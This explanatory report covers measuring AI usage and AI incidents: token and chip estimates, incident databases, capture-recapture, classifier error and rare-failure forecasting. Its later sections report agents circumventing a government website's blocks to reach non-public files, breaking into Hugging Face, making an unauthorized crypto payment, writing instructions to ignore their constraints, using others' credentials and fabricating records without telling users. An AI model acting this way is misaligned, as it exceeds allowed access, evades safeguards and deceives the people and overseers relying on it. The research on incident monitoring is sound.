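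Another intermediary, Vercel, records spending as well as tokens. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65.1% of the money spent through Vercel but handled 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Those shares imply that customers paid about 4.4 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's. DeepSeek passed Google that month to take second place by tokens. That ranking is weak evidence of the two companies' overall size, because Google's own products don't send their requests through Vercel.

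### Counting tokens

Google publishes the broadest company total of tokens processed. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion a month in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) in May 2026. Its APIs were handling about 19 billion tokens a minute at that time, or 0.8 quadrillion a month. If the total includes API traffic, about three-quarters of Google's tokens came from its own products, including search summaries that many people did not request. OpenAI has reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute for its APIs, but that figure excludes ChatGPT.

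Token counts measure work better than user counts do, but they can rise even when AI has no more users and those users get no more out of it. Incidents divided by Google's token count would have fallen sevenfold over the last year even if the number of incidents had stayed the same.

Estimates of the world total look as if they disagree:

| Who estimated it | Figure as published | Quadrillion tokens a month |
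|---|---|---|
| Exponential View, as Epoch AI reports it | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 13 |
| Exponential View, in a later report | over 30 quadrillion a month | over 30 |
| SanDisk | 150 quadrillion in 2026 | 12.5 |
| A tracker cited by I/O Fund | 370 trillion a day | 11 |

*O paradoxo dos tokens* (Exame, 2026) reports the later figure from the research firm Exponential View, as well as 14-fold growth in a year. At that rate the total more than doubles in four months, so any token total needs a date. The firm's two figures are consistent if they describe dates about four months apart.

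The last two figures in the table come from TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026). TechRadar finds SanDisk's figure plausible because it is similar to the others, but notes that SanDisk counts tokens generated and Google counts tokens processed. The figures may therefore not agree. Output is only about 12% of the tokens in OpenRouter's average request, and at that ratio 150 quadrillion generated tokens would mean well over 1,000 quadrillion processed. SanDisk, which sells storage to data centers, has not published its inputs. It also calculated what the world's infrastructure could support rather than what people use.

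China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, or 4.3 quadrillion a month, about a third of Exponential View's earlier total. OpenRouter handles a tiny part of the world's traffic. Inc. Russia describes OpenRouter's figures as seven-day averages, which would normally mean tokens per day, while El Universal treats them as weekly totals. OpenRouter's traffic from people and agents together would account for about 0.9% of Exponential View's later total if the figures are daily, and 0.1% if they are weekly.

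### From tokens to chips

At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, the number of chips needed to serve a model is

chips = tokens × 2 × active parameters ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time)

For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters would use 10^26 FLOP to process 10^15 tokens in a month. An H100 running at 30% of its 16-bit peak would do 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP in 30 days, so the work would take about 130,000 H100s. At 10% utilization, it would take about 390,000. The same calculation with Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens gives 420,000 to 1.25 million H100s.

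Google has not said how large its models are on average, or whether its total includes cached tokens. Google's token count, with 50 billion active parameters, 20% utilization and no caching, gives an estimate of about 620,000 H100s. The next table starts from this estimate and changes one assumption at a time. All the ranges are illustrative guesses.

| Assumption | Range tried | H100s needed | Highest ÷ lowest |
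|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5 to 200 billion | 62,000 to 2.5 million | 40 |
| Share of tokens not cached | 15% to 100% | 94,000 to 620,000 | 7 |
| Utilization | 30% to 10% | 420,000 to 1.25 million | 3 |
| Peak speed | 8-bit or 16-bit | 310,000 or 620,000 | 2 |

Model size is the main factor in how much compute each token takes. Search summaries could run on a very small model and difficult programming tasks on a very large one, but a token total counts their tokens equally.

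The formula also ignores the time chips spend fetching data from memory. A model reads its input all at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then writes its output one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Epoch AI calculated how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them once takes 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 0.87 seconds.

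Serving many users at once reduces the fetching needed per token, because one fetch produces a token for each user. With 8,000 input tokens per request, adding users stops helping at about 870 simultaneous users, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000 input tokens, it stops helping at about 130.

Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 real test runs, which lowered its estimate of the rack's output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. It concluded that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. For every 1,000 output tokens, the low figure assumes 128,000 input tokens and the high figure assumes 8,000. Counting input as well narrows the range to between 65 and 180 billion tokens a second.

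Exponential View's earlier world total is about 5 billion tokens a second, which would occupy only 3–8% of those chips. Yet Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) describes the company as short of computing capacity. Developers may be running models much larger than Kimi K2.6, and they also need many chips for research and spare chips for busy hours. Real systems may be less efficient than the model predicts, since it overestimated the test runs fivefold on average before the adjustment. The token totals may also omit a lot of use. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a chip count is a poor basis for estimating use.

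Newer chips make it even harder to infer AI use from chip data. Epoch AI estimates that the total agent workload that all AI chips sold could handle grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their combined peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate assumes an agent workload with 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones per request, which favors chips with large, fast memory. By this measure, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s. However, when Epoch AI tested the GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, it got about half the calculated throughput, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

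### Research, training and serving

Inferring use from a developer's chips also requires knowing what share of them serves users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It starts from OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing power and assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles the mix Nvidia sold. A second calculation, which divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by rental prices, gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000, so the close match for 2025 is partly luck.

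OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, whereas R&D had taken more the year before. At Anthropic, the share spent on serving has fallen. Press reports collected by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving and $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025, which makes serving 40% of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that serving paying customers took at most 27% of an $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025, so the falling share does not mean that customers used Claude less.

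These are shares of spending, and they depend on accounting choices. Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude accounted for up to $640 million more, which would raise the share for all outside users to about 34%.

The two companies' compute figures also cover different things. Anthropic's include the computing it pays for when Amazon or Google serves Claude to their own customers, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. OpenAI's figures probably exclude Microsoft's computing for OpenAI models, which could equal up to 25% of those figures.

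Research and training are even harder to separate. Epoch AI calculates that the share of final training runs in MiniMax's research and development compute falls from 23% to about 12% when its Hailuo family of video models is excluded. The compute cost of the main Hailuo model is uncertain, with a range of $5 million to $51 million.

### Private and internal use

People and companies can run an open-weight model on their own or rented chips without telling its developer. Google has counted over 900 million downloads of its Gemma models, but download counts don't show how much a model is used. One person may download a model ten times and never use it, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of employees. An outsider would see at most that the company had rented chips.

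Chip counts set only a loose ceiling on this kind of use. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta total 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, a little under a third of the 20 million sold by then. Some of the rest were not yet running, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* says only that the five probably used less than half of the world's working capacity. The other working capacity includes advertising systems, Chinese developers and rented chips as well as open-weight models, and nobody has published a reliable breakdown.

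The press sometimes reports how much AI large companies use internally. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 700 million each. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. This is a scenario for future demand and a bad estimate of present use, because engineers at those companies probably use AI far more than most.

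Models that a developer uses only inside its own company have no outside users and send no traffic through intermediaries. Anthropic's filing combines the cost of internal use with that of training and research, for a total of at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Internal use could be a small or large part of that. Epoch AI has reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Such growth can't last long, and the size of the spending can't be calculated from it without a starting level.

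### Reach as a legal criterion

The scale of use also has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act lets the European Commission consider a model's reach, as well as its training compute, when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. It also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion, but sets no threshold.

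*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It focuses mainly on bias. A model that slants its answers slightly can do little harm with a thousand users, but with many millions it could shift public opinion, even if other models are far more capable.

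They reject surveys as a way to measure reach, because the law applies to a specific model and most people know only that they used ChatGPT, not which model. Surveys would also have to be large and frequent, since a model can pass the threshold one month and drop below it a few months later. Downloads, search volume and press coverage measure popularity rather than reach, can't be limited to the EU, and are easy to manipulate in some cases.

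Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports from any company that makes a model available to enough people, even if it didn't develop the model. Each report would give the number of registered users, internet addresses and API customers that sent the model more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the numbers for each model. The total would include use of an open-weight model that a large firm runs for its own staff, as long as the firm reports it. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the EU to demand such reports.

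The sum would count some people twice, for example if they use the same model through two companies. Röttger and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible but offer no data. The definition of a user may be a bigger problem. It includes anyone who gives a model an input but excludes anyone who only sees its output, and a person who types a search and gets an AI summary arguably does both. Counting such people could add hundreds of millions of users to a single model's total. Because reach counts people, a customer with 10,000 agents would also count as one user, the same as a customer with one agent.

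## How many AI incidents never reach a public record?

Researchers need both a count of incidents and an estimate of use to find out whether AI is becoming more harmful per use. Public databases list several thousand incidents, most taken from news stories. Nobody knows how many others occurred, and researchers can't work this out from the databases alone, because unreported incidents leave no trace in them.

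### From an event to a database entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six stages between a harmful event and an entry in a public database:

1. Detection: someone notices the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognizes that an AI system contributed to it.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
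4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses at these six stages compound. If, for illustration, 70% of events got through each stage, only about 12% (0.7^6) would end up in the database, even though no single stage would lose most of its cases. Perfect disclosure would raise the share only to 17%, because the other five stages would still lose cases.

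Some kinds of incident are far more likely to reach a public record than others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. A fatal self-driving car crash, by contrast, attracts reporters and a regulator. If crashes passed each stage 95% of the time and credit cases 30% of the time, the database would include 74% of the crashes and 0.07% of the credit cases. Even if the two were equally common, it would list about a thousand crashes for every credit case.

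### How the databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles they happen to read about incidents. Editors review each submission and accept near misses as well as actual harm. In about May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the database. By then it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

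The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It includes controversies that another database might not count as incidents, such as OpenAI's reported use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. The repository held 905 entries in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Its definition of an incident excludes events that never become public.

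The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. Around May 2026, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Some of the monitor's entries are duplicates. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can record a lawsuit filed months after an accident as a second incident. Other entries don't describe an event. OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), for example, describes a laboratory finding on how flawed training data can make a model behave badly.

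Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cleaned and merged the three collections in *Whose Risks Count?*, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together held 2,872 of these, and only the OECD monitor had the other 6,129.

All three collections reflect what the press chooses to cover. By May 2024, the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times had supplied more of the AIID's reports than any other outlets, and four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. AIAAIC linked 47% of its entries to the United States alone, against 6% for China and 2% for India. Americans may use AI more than most people, but the databases can't show how much of the difference comes from use and how much from coverage. Tesla, Facebook and Google, whose failures make news, appeared most often in the AIID as operators of the systems involved.

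To add what companies know about incidents, the AIID's editors have tried marking official responses from developers and operators since 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found such responses for only 5.8% of new incidents, so most entries rely on press accounts alone.

Database editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. An editor could enter it as one incident or as one for every family. A chatbot that gives the same bad answer to thousands of people raises the same problem. Two careful editors could therefore produce very different totals from the same facts, and a database can include an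 event but leave out most of the harm.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describe any risk a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to see whether companies disclose the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted AI incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. For the 1,901 incidents where it was possible, they checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

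In half of these cases (950), the company did not mention the type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose what might cost them money, and harm spread over the whole public rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

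The share of incidents whose risk type companies did not mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning that AI may make mistakes counts as a mention, and companies now include many such warnings. They reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%.

That figure covers only incidents that were already in a public database, so it misses any that neither the press nor the company reported. It also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent. Language models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

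Researchers could learn more about the missing cases by searching in the opposite direction, starting with incidents that companies had reported first and looking them up in the databases. The share they found would directly estimate the databases' coverage, at least for the kinds of incidents that companies report.

### Estimating the missing cases

*Capture-recapture* is a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Two incident databases can serve as the two catches:

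total ≈ (entries in A × entries in B) ÷ entries in both

Suppose database A has 400 entries and database B has 300, with 100 in both. A contains a third of B's entries. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there were 1,200 in total. Together, the databases list 600 different incidents, so half are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being in A makes an incident no more likely to be in B. This assumption fails badly if both databases draw on the same newspapers. Suppose the press reported 1,200 incidents and missed another 10,000. If A picked up a third of the reported incidents and B independently picked up a quarter, they would again have 400 and 300 entries with 100 in common. The formula would again give 1,200, the number of incidents in the press, when the true total was 11,200.

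If the databases also tend to include the same stories, they share more entries and the estimate falls further. AIAAIC was among the AIID's top contributors by May 2024, with 25 incidents, so the two are not separate collections. Missed matches raise the estimate. An analyst who recognized only 50 of the 100 shared entries would get a total of 2,400.

The estimate from the merged data depends heavily on how many incidents the databases share. If the OECD monitor had 1,000 of the 2,872 incidents in the other two databases, it would hold 7,129 in all, and the formula would give a total of about 20,500. If it had 2,000 of them, the formula would give about 11,700. All three databases depend on the press, so either total would mostly cover incidents that reached the news.

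An analyst who distrusts these assumptions can calculate bounds instead. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying the bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski to incident databases. The analyst assumes only a range for the share of incidents that are recorded, then calculates the corresponding range for the total. If the AIID's 1,460 incidents are between 5% and 50% of the real total, that total is between 2,920 and 29,200.

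Bounds are also useful for questions about the mix of incidents. Let p be the share of recorded incidents that are system failures, and u the share of all incidents that are unreported. The unreported incidents could include no system failures or consist of nothing else, so the true share of system failures lies between

p(1 − u) and p(1 − u) + u

In the study of company filings, 42% of reported incidents were system failures. If half of all incidents are unreported, the true share could be anywhere from 21% to 71%. If 88% are unreported, as in the six-stage example, the range is 5% to 93%. Narrowing these ranges takes either more data or an assumption about what the unreported incidents are like.

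A third way to estimate the gap is to borrow reporting rates from aviation or drug safety, which both have long-established reporting systems. Epoch AI similarly used detection rates from tax evasion and fraud to estimate chip smuggling. In both cases, the borrowed rates may not fit the new field. An airplane crash is hard to miss, and specialist investigators publish a detailed account of it. A patient with a side effect usually knows which drug they took. But someone denied a loan based on a model's output may not know that a model was involved, so rates from aviation or drug safety would probably make AI reporting look more complete than it is.

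A comparison within AI would be more reliable. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving features. Researchers could calculate what share of those crashes appears in the AIID. The result would apply only to car crashes, which are among the incidents most likely to reach the news, so the share for most other harms should be lower.

### Why a count can rise

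The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share recorded

Any of these can raise the count. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for conversations in which American users sought help from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted an outcome as harmful if the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

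OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that a chatbot responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, even though the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

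The databases show a larger increase than the estimates do. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The AIID had two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. If the estimates are right, harmful conversations increased by much less than a factor of three, so the share that reached the AIID must have grown by a factor of about 1.8. Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides were drawing attention to the subject at the time, which may have contributed, but with numbers this small, chance could also explain much of the rise.

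The estimates are rough. OpenAI's test results come from conversations it describes as challenging, so chatbots probably did better in ordinary ones, and the 4 million may be far too high. The whole improvement is also based on one company's measurements of its own models, applied to every other company's chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in use, and gave a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell. They argue that comparing two periods cancels out any constant bias, but the AIID's coverage probably changed between the periods.

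A count of incidents can also grow more slowly than the incidents themselves. The AIID had 657 incidents in May 2024, 962 in March 2025 and 1,460 in about May 2026, so it grew by about 30 a month in the first period and 35 in the second. AI use grew many times faster. The more plausible explanation is that the database is edited by hand and can grow only as fast as its volunteers and editors can work. The alternative is that incidents per use fell steeply.

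### What OpenAI has published

When an incident happens inside an AI company, outsiders can learn of it only if the company publishes it or someone else notices the effects. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models did something their developers had not authorized and would not have wanted. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one case from June, a model made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, which OpenAI discovered in September.

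The 19 cases can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behavior and findings that challenge assumptions, so repeat examples of a familiar problem are unlikely to appear. One case can also include many events. A single report covers 27 occasions on which a model wrote unrelated instructions into its own notes, including instructions to ignore its normal constraints. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI described its first six reports under the new policy as neither comprehensive nor evidence of how often such behavior occurs.

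Outsiders have been the first to publicize some incidents. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had already detected, attributed and recorded the episode but decided not to disclose it. It later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

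OpenAI did not immediately know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and accounts differ on how it found out. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face weeks later. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that the break-in went unnoticed for about a week before OpenAI and independent researchers identified it.

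Independent lists can fill part of the gap. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a register called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It too can include only cases that somebody has documented.

### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the site blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and reached files that were not public. The Australian government believes the agent took no personal information.

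OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10, and the agency passed the report to the national cybersecurity authorities five days later. OpenAI's notification came 84 days after the breach, 54 of them before OpenAI discovered it and 30 after. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

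OpenAI emailed its notification to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government's systems had not flagged the intrusion, and officials are examining why. If OpenAI had not reviewed its records, or if the agency had taken the email for a hoax, the breach might never have become public. Three other government websites may also have been affected, but investigators have not confirmed this.

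### What reporting laws would catch

OpenAI's disclosures are largely voluntary, but some governments now require developers to report certain incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

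If these deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident, OpenAI would have had to report a breach like the one in Australia by August 14 under New York's rule and by August 26 under California's. Either rule would have shortened the 30-day delay, but not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery can even give a company a reason not to look for incidents. How much a company finds depends on its internal monitoring, which these deadlines don't change.

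It is also unclear whether the two state laws would cover the Medicare breach. Mengesha and colleagues describe the laws as covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, at a handful of developers. The agent did break into a computer system, but the data were not sensitive and nobody was hurt. Neither law requires the reports to be public, so Australians might have learned nothing even with full compliance.

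The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers and operators of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, will have to report to national authorities, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Act doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports, and its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

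*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends two incident-reporting systems for the United States. Companies would have to disclose severe incidents, and anyone could report other incidents anonymously to a register modeled on NASA's for aviation. The anonymous register could collect near misses and embarrassing mistakes that no law covers. But it would not show how common they are, because nobody would know what share of people chose to report them.

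Deliberate misuse would remain the hardest to count. A criminal who clones a voice for fraud won't report it, the victim may never learn that the voice was artificial, and failed attempts usually leave no record. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they concluded that they could not tell from the available data whether either was getting worse.

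## What does checking a sample of AI activity say about rare failures?

Public databases depend on somebody reporting a failure, but AI companies also hold logs of what their models did, including failures that nobody reported. The logs are too large for people to read in full, so a company can have reviewers read a random sample or have software search for signs of failure. Both methods work much better for common failures than for rare ones.

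### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen interactions and find no failures. As with an inspector's random checks, all n draws miss with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. Setting that to 5% gives a simple rule:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check 10,000 random interactions and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, such a sample would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For a service with a billion interactions a day, a rate at that bound would mean about 300,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and reviewers could not tell from the sample. To lower the bound to one failure a day, they would have to read about three billion random interactions without finding a failure.

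A failure that occurs once in a million interactions would happen 1,000 times a day on this service, but the sample would have only a 1% chance of including one.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognize every failure they read. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. It also assumes that the interactions are independent. If all 10,000 come from 500 users, and failures depend mostly on who is using the model and for what, the sample is closer to 500 independent observations, and the bound rises toward 60 in 10,000.

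### Correcting for classifier errors

Software can check every interaction, which removes the sampling error but adds errors of its own. A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories, in this case failures and everything else. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless interactions that it leaves unflagged, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Flagged traffic is a mixture of real failures and false alarms, and separating the two gives

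true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity flags 0.5% of traffic. The true rate is then 0.003 ÷ 0.798, or about 0.38%. The next table keeps the flagged share and sensitivity the same and varies the specificity.

| Specificity | True failure rate | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
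| 99.9% | 0.50% | 80% |
| 99.8% | 0.38% | 60% |
| 99.7% | 0.25% | 40% |
| 99.6% | 0.13% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

If the specificity is 0.3 percentage points lower than the company believes, there may be no failures. An error in the sensitivity matters less. If the sensitivity is 60% instead of 80%, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.38% to 0.50%.

A company can measure specificity by running the classifier on interactions that people have judged harmless. If the classifier wrongly flags two out of 1,000, the best estimate of specificity is 99.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.3% to 99.98%, and the true failure rate could be from zero to 0.6%. Measuring specificity to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 190,000 harmless interactions.

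Reading a sample of the flagged interactions takes less work. If 60% of them turn out to be real failures, the classifier has caught failures in 0.3% of traffic, and dividing by the 80% sensitivity gives 0.38% again. This calculation still requires the sensitivity, though not the specificity. To measure sensitivity, reviewers have to search the unflagged interactions, of which only about one in 1,300 is a failure in this example.

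### OpenAI's estimate of mental health emergencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to the model. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched its real traffic for matches. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares came to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group.

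OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these figures considerably, and that a system that catches a useful share of such conversations will also raise false alarms. It did not publish how often its system missed real cases or raised false alarms. The estimate for psychosis and mania is only 0.01% of messages, so a false-alarm rate of one message in 10,000 would be enough to produce it without a single real case. At that rate, someone who sends 20 messages a week would have a 0.2% chance of being falsely flagged that week, almost three times the share of users that OpenAI reported. OpenAI may well have had a lower error rate or corrected for false alarms, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

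OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. Missed cases don't distort a comparison like this if the detector misses the same share in both periods, but false alarms still do. In the earlier example, the flagged share falls by 40%, from 0.5% to 0.3%, when the true rate falls by two-thirds. Experts also disagree about which responses are bad. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

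The estimates are more than a year old. OpenAI expected its methods to keep changing and warned that later figures might not be comparable, so a different share in a future report would not necessarily mean that users had changed.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A log shows only what the model did on one occasion. A developer can learn more by running the same query many times, because a query that usually gets a safe answer may get a harmful one in, say, one attempt out of 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases:

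−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, and the analyst estimates c and k from the ten highest values in a small test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behavior once in 22,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 150. The left side of the equation has then halved, from 10 to 5. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in n, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the behavior about once in 12 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 29% of the time. A developer could therefore expect the behavior in a large deployment even if every answer in a small test was safe.

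Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked several Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest among as many as 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were between two tiny probabilities, so they matter less in practice. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest few.

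Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They expect the method to work for a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones, but did not test this. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. In real deployment, queries can differ from the test set because users find new uses for a model and people trying to misuse it change their queries when the first ones fail.

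Developers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that act as auditors, repeatedly changing a task to provoke misbehavior. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records for lost data without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, even one too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, but it can't show how often the failure happens in normal use, because the auditors chose the conditions that would produce it.

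### Which activity the monitors cover

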